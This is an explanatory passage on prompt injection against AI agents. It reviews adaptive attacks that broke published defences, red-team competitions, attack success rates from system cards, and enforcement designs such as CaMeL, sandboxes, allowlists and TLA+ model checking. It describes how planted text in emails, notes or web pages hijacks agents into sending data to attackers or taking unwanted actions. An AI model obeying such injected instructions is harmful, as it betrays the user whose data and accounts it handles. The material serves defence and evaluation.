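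(1/N) · Σ s(x), over the texts x in L.

An adaptive attacker wants one text that succeeds often, and can look for it outside the list of attacks used to test the defence. A defence can bring the average success rate on that list close to zero but hardly lower the highest success rate an attacker can find. Suppose a filter on Maria's mailbox stops 99 of the 100 attack emails on a list. The attacks' static success rate is 1 per cent, but an attacker who learns which email got through can send it to everybody who uses the filter.

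Lists of known attacks also go out of date. They contain attacks written against older models, often before the defence existed, so its designers could study them. If the designers train a model on some listed attacks and test it on similar ones, they learn only how well it recognises attacks of that kind. Wang and colleagues collected 37 attack papers, 14 of which used automated optimisation to find attacks. Defences and benchmarks still relied mainly on hand-written templates, and Wang and colleagues call the result a "false sense of security".

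The word "adaptive" also has two meanings. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that machine-learning researchers use it for an attacker who knows the defence, while security specialists use it for one who keeps trying and learns from each failure. A test can include either trait without the other, and the difference matters for several of the results below.

### Twelve defences, attacked again

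In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, choosing for each a method that they expected to work against it. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They used three automated methods, which propose attacks, score the results and improve on the best, and ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

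Ten of the 12 defences deal with prompt injection, and the other two only with jailbreaks. The results for the ten were similar across very different techniques:

- Two defences add wording to the prompt to keep the model on the user's task. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time, and adaptive ones more than 95 per cent.
- Two retrain the model to ignore injected instructions. One went from 2 per cent to 96 per cent on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks for agents. The other failed in every case the team tried.
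- Four are detectors that screen text for attacks. Adaptive attacks beat three of them more than 90 per cent of the time and the fourth 71 per cent.
- Two rely on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. The team got past one of them every time and past the other in 95 per cent of cases.

An automated attacker that knew nothing about MELON, the last of these defences, succeeded 76 per cent of the time, and one with full knowledge of its design succeeded 95 per cent of the time. Secrecy therefore helped a little, but MELON mostly failed even with it.

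On a subset of scenarios and defences, the human participants in the competition succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent. A case counted as a human success if any participant broke it, so the result reflects the combined effort of a crowd rather than the skill of a typical attacker.

These percentages don't predict what will happen to the next malicious email in Maria's inbox. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. They also gave the automated attacker the detectors' confidence scores, which an outsider might not see, and mostly tested each defence by itself. They still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. The firm conclusion is that the original tests had made weak defences look nearly perfect.

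### Can a defence make things worse?

Zhu, Dong and colleagues reported in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (April 2026) that some defences had made agents easier to hijack. They tested nine open models on AgentDojo's banking tasks, combining 16 user requests, nine attacker goals and four types of attack into 576 cases. Without any defence, the attacker succeeded in 82 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The researchers then tried six common defences, including warnings in the prompt, keyword filters and a second model acting as judge.

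Zhu and colleagues' clearest example of a defence doing harm is one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. It raised the attack success rate against the model Qwen3-14B by about one percentage point from 81.94 per cent. That is about six of 576 cases, which could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that such additions distract the model.

Results from He and colleagues include slightly larger increases in attack success. On a small Llama model, one detector raised the success rate of one type of attack from 9.29 to 12.38 per cent, and another raised that of a different type from 12.86 to 15.71 per cent, with 420 cases for each type. Yet both detectors lowered the average success rate across five types of attack, as did every other defence in that comparison. So a defence can probably backfire against particular attacks, but the published effects are small. Zhu and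 colleagues have stronger evidence for their other finding, that the defences they tested did little to prevent hijacking. They used fixed attacks, so an adaptive attacker would presumably have done at least as well.

They also noticed that hijacked models were unusually uncertain in their choice of words, even though they obeyed at once. They therefore proposed a detector that reads the model's internal activations just before it calls a tool. The detector was highly accurate in their tests, but several detectors that Nasr and colleagues later beat had also been highly accurate in tests. The new one needs to be tested against attackers who adapt to it before anyone relies on it.

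### What hundreds of human attackers achieved

Competitions give a better idea of what determined people can do against leading models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one with a $40,000 prize pool. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen.

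Each participant controlled one piece of content that the agent would read, such as an email or a file. To succeed, they had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and give the user a final reply that showed no sign of it. A program checked for the action in most scenarios, and a language model graded the reply. About 3 per cent of attempts succeeded, or 8,648.

The models date from 2025, and attack success rates differed widely between them, at 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against each model accumulated at a fairly steady pace, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

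General ability explained little of the difference in resistance. Models with higher scores on a hard science test tended to be more resistant, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.31) and not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more, and they note that the 2025 results of ART, another large public competition on agents, suggested the same.

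After the competition, researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. Testing a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones can therefore make it look invulnerable. The results also show that a single attack that beats a strong model threatens many others.

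Many of the successful attacks were also near-copies of one another. One group of 63 almost identical attacks succeeded across 21 scenarios and nine models with only minor changes. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes something similar in the AgentBeats Security Arena, a 2026 competition that the company ran with the University of California, Berkeley. Many of the 1,433 winning attacks followed the same pattern against agents in unrelated lines of business.

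### When a red team keeps finding the same attack

Developers collect successful attacks partly to train agents against them, but repetition makes such a collection less useful than its size suggests. On 20 November 2026, Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported that agents trained on the bigger of two collections were easier to hijack than agents trained on the smaller one. The finding comes from a paper by He and colleagues, which did not find that agents did worse with such training than without it.

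He et al. ran two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small models on 560 practice tasks. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith looked far more effective: it broke 68.75 per cent of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, compared with 33.39 per cent and 4,282 for RL-Hammer. The researchers then trained separate copies of each model on each generator's successful attacks and tested them on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, using three attack methods not used in the training. Two of these could revise an attack about 250 times per task.

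They trained the agents in two ways. Reinforcement learning rewards an agent for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. Imitation trains it to repeat under attack what it did without one. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful of the three methods broke. The last column is for a third attack generator, which He and colleagues built.

| Agent and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
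|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker agent in three of the four comparisons, but two of those differences are only one or two tasks, so nearly all the evidence comes from the first row. The test was also deliberately hard. According to Zorz, the team chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against an untrained Qwen3-4B, so even the agent that lost 19 of them had improved.

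He and colleagues suspect that the generators kept reusing whatever worked. Both generators encourage variety by rewarding differences in wording, which they can produce without finding a new strategy. To check, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack worked and grouped the descriptions into recurring strategies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how fully those strategies explained a set of attacks from another source. As RL-Hammer's collection grew, its score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's score stopped rising after the first two of nine checkpoints.

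The generator from He and colleagues earns extra credit when a successful attack doesn't fit the strategies it has already found. Its scores reached about 0.60 and 0.77, and training on its attacks gave the best result in every row of the table. It also produced the largest collection, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, so size does no harm in itself. They acknowledge that the collections differ in size and sampling as well as variety, which makes it hard to attribute the whole improvement to variety.

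The full PIPETTE method also trains the agent to check that each planned action serves the user's request. Against Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, the stronger of the two revising attackers succeeded on 70 per cent of the 40 tasks before training and 5 per cent afterwards. Against GPT-OSS-20B, its success rate fell from 92.5 to 10 per cent. The agents remained useful after training. Qwen3.6-27B completed 92.78 per cent of ordinary tasks, down from 93.81 per cent.

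These are among the most encouraging published results for training, but the attackers were adaptive in only one of the two senses. They learned from each failure, but they were not told how PIPETTE works, and a small model with 4 billion parameters wrote their attacks. Nasr and colleagues' experience suggests that attackers with more knowledge and resources would do better. PIPETTE also gathers all its attacks against the original model before training begins. In image recognition, as Nasr and colleagues note, training gave meaningful protection only when researchers kept generating new attacks against the model as it changed.

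### One attempt, two hundred attempts and added safeguards

Developers publish test results for new models in system cards, some of which now show how an attack's success rate rises with repeated attempts. VentureBeat reported such figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. When the agent operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6 per cent without the safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

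The same model withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without safeguards. The agent's task made a bigger difference than the safeguards did. The rise from 17.8 to 78.6 per cent was slower than it would have been if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, which suggests that some scenarios were much harder to break than others.

Later models have done better. Digital Applied (2026) summarises the June system card for Claude Fable 5, in which adaptive attacks on coding agents had a success rate of 0.41 per cent against Fable 5 and 2.09 per cent against Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts allowed per scenario for both.

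OpenAI's later results still show the gap between direct and indirect injection that TechRepublic reported for GPT-5.6 Sol in August. By October, GPT-6 Sol was failing against about 0.01 per cent of direct attacks and 2.87 per cent of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The indirect figure matters more for an assistant like Maria's, which mostly reads other people's messages.

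The figures for Fable 5 and GPT-6 Sol are for earlier versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November.

### What a lower rate is worth

There is good evidence that models are getting harder to hijack. One example is Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 with Opus 4.8. Another is Dziemian and colleagues' replay of the 2,679 successful attacks, which worked 45 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent of the time against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison slightly favours the newer model because some of the attacks had originally succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but at most 369 can have done so, too few to explain the gap.

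A lower success rate also means that attackers must make more attempts, each of which takes time and gives the defender another chance to notice. In the competition, attackers needed an average of about 200 attempts per success against Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers outside a competition usually know less than the participants, who could read the agent's conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. An opportunist who sends one email to a stranger's assistant probably has a much lower chance of success.

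The benefit is smaller against an attacker who can practise on their own copy of a product, because they can fail in private and send only the email that worked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The attacker can also use the same text on many people, and an agent may read thousands of outside messages and pages a day. A fall from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent is a real improvement for a company choosing a model, but the company can't work out from it how many attacks to expect.

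### Why figures from different laboratories rarely compare

The sevenfold difference between Fable 5's 0.41 per cent and GPT-6 Sol's 2.87 per cent is very weak evidence of their relative safety, because the two companies used different attackers, tasks and environments. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in the company's own test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

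A model's attack success rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario. In the competition, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5 per cent of attempts and 35 per cent of scenarios. Both figures are correct and come from the same data, and a developer could publish either as the model's attack success rate.

The definition of success matters nearly as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and in roughly half of those its reply also hid what had happened. The published rate of 8.5 per cent counts only the attempts where it did both.

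Results also depend on the strength of the attacker. Nasr and colleagues broke Meta SecAlign, a training-based defence, in 96 per cent of cases on AgentDojo. A test by He and colleagues on the same benchmark, also using an evolutionary search, found an attack success rate of 12.5 per cent. But their attacker was a small model with 248 attempts per task, and they applied the defence to a small Llama model on which attacks succeeded in only 17.5 per cent of tasks without any protection.

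A low attack success rate, like that Llama model's, can result from limited ability, because an agent that often fails to do what its user wants will probably also fail to do what an attacker wants. Llama completed only 40 per cent of its users' ordinary tasks, while Qwen3.6-27B, also undefended, completed 94 per cent. The same attacker succeeded against Qwen on 70 per cent of the tasks used to test Llama.

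Researchers adapt shared benchmarks, so results from the same one may not be comparable. On AgentDojo, Zhu and colleagues found that attacks against an undefended Qwen3-4B succeeded 96 per cent of the time. A study by He and colleagues reported an average of 33 per cent for a later version of that model. The first team used only the banking tasks and added its own attacks, while the second used all four groups of tasks and a different set of attacks.

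Some defences also block attacks but leave the agent unable to do much of its work. PromptGuard, a detector, cut the success rate of one type of attack on Qwen3-4B to 0.24 per cent, but the agent then completed only 16 per cent of its users' tasks under attack. With PIPETTE, the attack succeeded 1.43 per cent of the time and the agent completed 58 per cent of the tasks. Comparing only attack success rates would wrongly favour PromptGuard. Wang and colleagues found that many benchmarks make this mistake more likely, because the user's request already contains everything the agent needs to know. In those benchmarks, a defence can discard outside content with little effect on task completion, but real agents often have to act on what they read.

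Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, likewise warn against directly comparing defences that work at different points in the system, such as training and input filtering. Differences in tasks, threat models and reporting make comparison even harder.

The competitions come closest to a common measure. Dziemian and colleagues gave all the models the same scenarios, except for three that could not process images and GPT-5.1, which joined partway through. They hid the models' names so that reputation would not influence which models people attacked. Most models drew 130 to 160 attackers each. But participants chose where to spend their time, and a few skilled people produced a disproportionate share of the successes. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the percentages, though it applies to models that their makers have since replaced.

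## What can controls outside the model guarantee?

Code outside the model can guarantee that certain data never leads to certain actions, however an attacker words the text and even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. The guarantee depends on a correct rule and on software that applies it without mistakes. The rule also stops the agent from doing some things its user wants.

Training and filters are meant to prevent prompt injection, and an enforcement layer limits the damage when an attack succeeds. This layer is code outside the model that allows, restricts or blocks the actions the model requests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) recommends such controls because research on prompt injection is still maturing and developers should not rely on detection alone.

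The most thoroughly studied example is CaMeL, which a Google DeepMind team described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison called it the first credible defence he had seen that doesn't just add more AI.

### How CaMeL handles one request

Suppose Maria asks her assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and tells it that the meeting notes contain his email address and the document's name. The CaMeL paper uses almost the same example. An ordinary agent would read the notes into its context window before choosing its next action. CaMeL divides the work between two models and an interpreter, a program that runs code one step at a time.

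A planning model receives Maria's request and a description of the available tools, but none of her files. It writes the whole job as a program in a restricted version of the language Python. In simplified form:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
title    = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
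send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The interpreter runs the first line and stores the notes without showing them to the planning model. It then passes them to a quarantined model, which has no tools. That model reads the notes and returns the two values the program specifies.

While the program runs, the interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. The paper calls these tags capabilities. A value computed from other values inherits their sources:

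sources(address) = sources(question) ∪ sources(notes).

The interpreter therefore has a record that the address came from the notes, which other people may have edited.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. Maria's policy might always allow a search of her notes but allow an email only to a known contact. If the address is in her contacts, the interpreter sends the document. Otherwise, she has to approve the email first.

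Willison (2023) proposed the division between two models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The CaMeL team found a weakness in that design. The quarantined model reads the notes, so text planted there could make it return an attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the assistant would send the document to the attacker. CaMeL added the tags and the policy check to prevent this.

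### Which deceptions get through

If someone plants an instruction in the notes to forward all of Maria's mail, the plan stays the same, because the planning model finished it before the notes were opened. The quarantined model may obey the instruction, but it has no tool for forwarding mail. A false address for Bob reaches the policy check, where the interpreter stops and asks Maria.

A false document title may cause the program to fetch the wrong document and send it to Bob, if the policy lets him read it. The attacker gains nothing from this unless Bob is an accomplice, but Maria has still sent something she didn't mean to.

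CaMeL also cannot verify whether a statement is true. Suppose Maria asks for a summary of the notes, and someone has falsely written in them that a client agreed to a higher price. The summary will probably repeat the claim, and Maria may send the client the wrong invoice herself, even though no tool call has broken a rule. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgement manipulation and distinguishes it from attacks in which the agent mistakes data for a command. The tags record that the claim came from the notes, which would help Maria check it if the assistant showed her the source.

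The hardest cases arise when the user tells the agent to follow a document. If Maria asks her assistant to pay a bill according to the instructions in a file, anyone who can edit the file can change the payment. CaMeL's threat model excludes such cases.

### The guarantee and its conditions

CaMeL can make an agent immune with respect to a short list of outcomes B. Let B contain just one, an email to an address that is neither on Maria's contact list nor approved by her. Then, with x again standing for the attacker's text,

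P(an outcome in B | x) = 0 for every x,

because the interpreter compares the address with the list and ignores whatever else the notes contain. As with a parameterised query, the protection extends to text that nobody has tested. It does not extend to outcomes that Maria's policy leaves out.

The first condition is therefore that the policy forbids the right things. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) gives the example of a banking agent with a list of allowed payees. The list blocks payments to any other account, but an injection can still make the agent pay a listed biller twice. To prevent that, whoever writes the policy has to think of adding another rule.

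The code that enforces the controls must also be correct. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found several flaws in CaMeL's interpreter. One allows a kind of leak that computer scientists have known about since the 1970s. It occurs when a program changes a variable only if a secret condition holds, such as a bank balance above some figure. If the condition fails, the unchanged variable also reveals something about the balance. But CaMeL marks the variable as secret only when the change takes place, so otherwise a later step can treat it as public.

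Another flaw is in the code that requests a new program when the last one fails. This code is outside the part of CaMeL that tracks tags. Whether the policy blocks a program can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal the secret one bit at a time.

Garby and colleagues wrote their own interpreter and proved in Lean that secret data cannot affect its public outputs, whatever untrusted text an attacker supplies. The theorem does not cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes. It also assumes that developers tag every data source correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool. The proof makes a mistake in the enforcing code much less likely, but it can't show that the policy is the one Maria needs.

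*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) uses the compiler of an existing programming language, Scala, to check the programs a model writes. Before a program runs, the compiler rejects it if it could send classified data to a forbidden destination. The design assumes that the model may write programs that serve the attacker. Users still have to trust the compiler, the library of tools and the software that runs the program.

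Finally, the tags have to stay with data as it moves between parts of a system. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL. One agent searched a database, another sent messages and a third coordinated the other two. The coordinator put a summary of the database results into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction, so its planning model read text that an attacker had planted in the database. The planning model then added an email to an outsider.

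Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending untrusted values between agents through a separate channel. They tested the fix on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, using CaMeL without policies so that the results depended only on the separation of planning from reading. Attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent separately and 0.0 per cent with the fix. The 0.2 per cent rate is low, but the guarantee is lost if any attack can change the plan.

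The same problem arises when an agent stores the results of one request and uses them in another. *SPA* (2026) extends planning before reading to these agents.

### CaMeL's results on AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (2024) contains 97 user tasks, 70 tools and 27 attacker goals, divided among simulated environments for office work, workplace chat, travel and banking. Pairing every task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 attacks.

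The CaMeL team wrote that its design "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. According to Garby and colleagues, the team counted two successful injections. One was a payment that followed an altered file. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and the benchmark's text matching counted the quotation as a successful attack.

When other researchers reran CaMeL for *SecureClaw* (2026), none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. SecureClaw, a competing design, completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's published code for the comparison, which may account for some of the shortfall.

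Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, with and without its policy checks, and compared it with Randori, an agent they built on their own interpreter. They ran each task three times. The table omits CaMeL runs that were attacked and did not finish.

| Model | System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | CaMeL without policy checks | 1 of 240 | 32 of 48 |
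| GPT-5.2 | CaMeL with policy checks | 0 of 231 | 18 of 48 |
| GPT-5.2 | Randori | 2 of 432 | 36 of 48 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | CaMeL without policy checks | 4 of 382 | 34 of 48 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | CaMeL with policy checks | 0 of 357 | 18 of 48 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Randori | 0 of 432 | 31 of 48 |

Nearly all the attacks failed even without the policy checks. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attacker needed an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. The checks stopped the few remaining attacks but also cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. The completion rates are rough because there were only 16 tasks.

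Randori completes more tasks because its planning model can declare in advance that a particular untrusted value, such as the amount in a bill, may be used in a protected action. This exception also let through both successful attacks, which were runs of the same payment involving an altered file. Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so the comparison probably favors Randori.

CaMeL has also done well against an attacker that learns from its failures. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models, using an automated attacker that had six rounds to improve each injection. CaMeL gave the best protection overall, but on four of the five models, agents using it completed the fewest ordinary tasks.

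Looser designs reduce task completion less. Progent restricts the agent to tool calls that fit a policy derived from the user's request, and ROPE allows a sensitive value only if it can be traced to the user. Neither lowered task completion by more than 7 percentage points. However, attacks on GPT-4o-mini still succeeded 7.7 per cent of the time against Progent, and some of the researchers behind AutoDojo also built ROPE.

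CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, the median AgentDojo task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens under CaMeL as with no defence. *CapLite* (2026) found a similar ratio with small models, at 93,700 tokens per task against 28,000 with no defence. In those tests, CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks. CapLite's own design let through none and completed about as many tasks, using 17,100 tokens per task.

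### Least privilege, sandboxes and allowlists

Simpler limits work without a second model or an interpreter. Least privilege means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires, so an assistant that summarises Maria's mail would have no tool for sending mail. A sandbox is a closed-off environment, such as a virtual machine, that keeps the agent away from files and passwords outside it. A network allowlist names the only addresses the agent's software may connect to. Engineers used all of these limits long before language models, and these limits work the same way whether or not an injection has succeeded.

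Rehberger recommended several controls outside the model after he got malicious code past Claude Code's auto mode. According to Willison (2026), Rehberger advises people who leave coding agents unattended to run them in a sandbox, restrict their network connections and keep passwords and keys out of the agents' reach.

The lethal trifecta implies that no agent should combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The Frontier Model Forum applies this rule to an email agent. The developer could let the agent process mail only from trusted senders, limit how much of the inbox it can reach, or let it write only to approved recipients. Each change removes or narrows one part of the combination but makes the agent less useful.

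The rule is worth following, but it only addresses data theft. An agent with no route for sending data out can still delete files or pay the wrong bill. Developers can also miss a route, as Superhuman did with its images. In July 2026 Willison described a similar gap in Claude's tool for opening web pages. The tool accepted only addresses from the user, from search results, or from links on pages it had already opened. A researcher, Ayush Paul, used the links on opened pages to extract a user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following those links.

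The guarantee in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* requires the agent to lose its exploitable tools no later than when it first reads untrusted content. Otherwise, an injected instruction could make the agent use those tools before the restriction takes effect.

### Approval without reading

Many systems ask a person to approve risky actions. This works if the person reads and understands each request, but people who see many requests tend to approve them automatically.

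Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous permission requests in a study of 1,053 paid software developers, which Willison reported in August 2026. During each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the developers refused it, whereas the company's auto mode would have blocked 89 per cent of those commands. Anthropic was making a case for auto mode, and paid testers may be less careful than people protecting their own files. Even so, human approval failed more than 86 per cent of the time in this test, so it should not be the only safeguard against serious damage by an agent.

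The wording of a request also determines what a person has approved. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes an agent that asks its user to approve a reply but treats the approval as permission to send any one email. An injected instruction can cause the agent to send private data first, which uses up the permission, so the harness blocks the real reply. If the permission covers only the exact message the user approved, the attacker cannot send anything else.

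When OpenAI's ChatGPT detects that the agent is about to pass information from a conversation to an outside party, it either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. A specific question like this is easier to answer well than a general request for permission.

Approval is also likely to work better when requests are rare. CaMeL can help by applying its policy to routine cases and asking Maria only about the exceptions. But a strict policy produces many exceptions, and the CaMeL paper lists user fatigue among the design's unsolved problems. The Frontier Model Forum adds that reviewing each output becomes impractical when several agents work in parallel, and that approvals may give only an illusion of oversight when people click through them.

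### Can open-ended agents accept the cost?

Some argue that these designs suit narrow tools but would ruin a general assistant, and some of the designs' supporters partly agree. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by 11 researchers whose recommended designs deliberately prevent agents "from solving arbitrary tasks". The researchers consider the added security worth the lost flexibility.

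How much an agent loses depends on how far its actions have to follow from what it reads. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final answer complete it whatever the data contain. If S(d) is the set of sequences that complete the task when the data are d, then the task is data-independent when

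⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible d.

Changing Maria's postal address to one she has typed in meets this definition. Sending Bob his document does not, because Bob's address and the document's title depend on the notes. CaMeL can still plan that task in advance because the steps are the same every time. If Maria says "do everything on my to-do list", the steps themselves depend on the list, so a model that cannot read it can plan little.

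Attacks also work best on requests like the last one. Ma and colleagues found that a standard attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded 87.5 per cent of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 per cent for the two more precise kinds of request.

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a more flexible system, FIDES, which plans one step at a time. It hides a tool's result from the planning model only when seeing it would restrict what the agent may do next. If the planning model needs something from a hidden result, a quarantined model can supply it in a fixed format. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With the same checks in force, it completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o.

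Agents that operate a computer through its screen seem an even worse fit for advance planning, since they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planning model write plans with branches for the different things that might appear on the screen. The plans averaged 213 lines of code, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed in the ordinary way, the planned version completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts.

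This performance is better than one might expect, though far below that of an ordinary agent. The guarantee is also weaker. An attacker cannot add a new action to the plan, but a misleading image, such as an advertisement made to look like a cookie notice, can send the agent down the wrong branch of the plan. A policy helps little because a click on a point on the screen has no fixed meaning, unlike a call to send an email. Foerster and colleagues used additional models to check the screen, but their attacks still got through.

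The loss in performance should shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their protocol reduced performance less for stronger models, and only modestly for the strongest. Better policies could also help. In the banking tests, only three of the 16 tasks, or nine of the 48 runs, required a protected action based on an untrusted file. CaMeL's policy checks reduced the number of successful runs by 14 with one model and by 16 with the other. The samples are small, but this suggests that some of the loss came from unnecessarily strict rules.

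Controls outside the model will still block some legitimate tasks however good the models become. When a user asks an agent to do whatever a stranger's document requests, a rule that stops the document from determining the agent's action also stops the task. This is a practical form of the trade-off that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian proved. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences, partly on tasks in which the agent must act on what it finds, and none combined high trustworthiness, high usefulness and low delay.

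The objection therefore holds for an assistant with full control of Maria's mailbox and vague instructions, but much less for jobs whose steps she can specify. A developer can also apply the strictest rules only to actions that are hard to undo. Maria's assistant could then read, search and draft freely, while ordinary code limits whom it may email and how much it may pay.

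## What does passing a runnable security check show?

Developers can test limits like these with a probe, a repeatable automated check that tries to violate one stated invariant. What a pass means depends on whether ordinary code or a language model determines the outcome.

Suppose Maria's assistant may email only her contacts. One probe sends the mail tool a request to email a stranger and passes if the tool refuses. The tool compares the address with a list, so it will refuse the same request tomorrow unless somebody changes the code or the list. A second probe puts the caterer's email in a test mailbox and passes if the assistant ignores the line about the menu. The model's output is partly random, so the assistant may ignore the line nine times and obey it the tenth. A developer can turn off the randomness, but an attacker can still change a word in the email and get a different result.

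Passing the first probe is conclusive for that one request, while passing the second is a single observation of a process whose results vary.

### How a model checker works

To cover more than one request at a time, engineers can use a model checker. This program works through a simplified description of the software, called a formal model, and tries every case within limits that the engineers choose. (A formal model has nothing to do with a language model.)

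Many engineers write formal models in a language called TLA+. *AgentRFC* (2026), a study of the protocols that connect agents, lists a model's three main parts: the system's starting state, a rule for which steps can follow, and the invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every state. A model checker called TLC then explores every state the system can reach. If a state breaks an invariant, TLC prints the steps that led there, called a counterexample.

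*An Example*, from Learn TLA+, shows the advantage of model checking over ordinary testing. Alice and Bob each have 10 in the bank, and a program moves money from her account to his. A test with a transfer of 5 passes. If the formal model allows any whole number from 1 to 20, the model checker TLC tries all twenty and finds that a transfer of 11 or more overdraws Alice's account.

The same method can check a rule for Maria's assistant. Let a be the number of emails she has approved and s the number the assistant has sent. Both start at zero, and two kinds of step can follow:

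- Maria approves an email, so a rises by 1.
- The assistant sends an email, so s rises by 1. The code allows this only if s < a.

If Maria approves at most three emails, the system has ten reachable states, and the invariant s ≤ a holds in all of them.

In this formal model, the assistant may try to send an email at any moment, whether Maria's request or an injection prompted it, so the result covers every injection without anyone having to predict its wording. Model checking therefore suits the enforcement layer much better than it suits the language model.

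TLC's result for Maria covers only up to three approvals. Vanlightly (2023), in *A primer on formal verification and TLA+*, explains that TLC searches by brute force and that some systems have a huge or even infinite number of states, so engineers often have to restrict the search. A short proof covers any number of approvals, because s can rise only when it is below a and so can never exceed it. TLA+ has a separate tool for writing such proofs, but Vanlightly has concentrated on model checking because it gives the most benefit for the time spent.

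### What OpenClaw's formal models cover

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through messaging apps. Its maintainers have published a set of TLA+ models, which OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)* calls a "security regression suite". A regression is a change that breaks something that used to work. The suite covers four areas.

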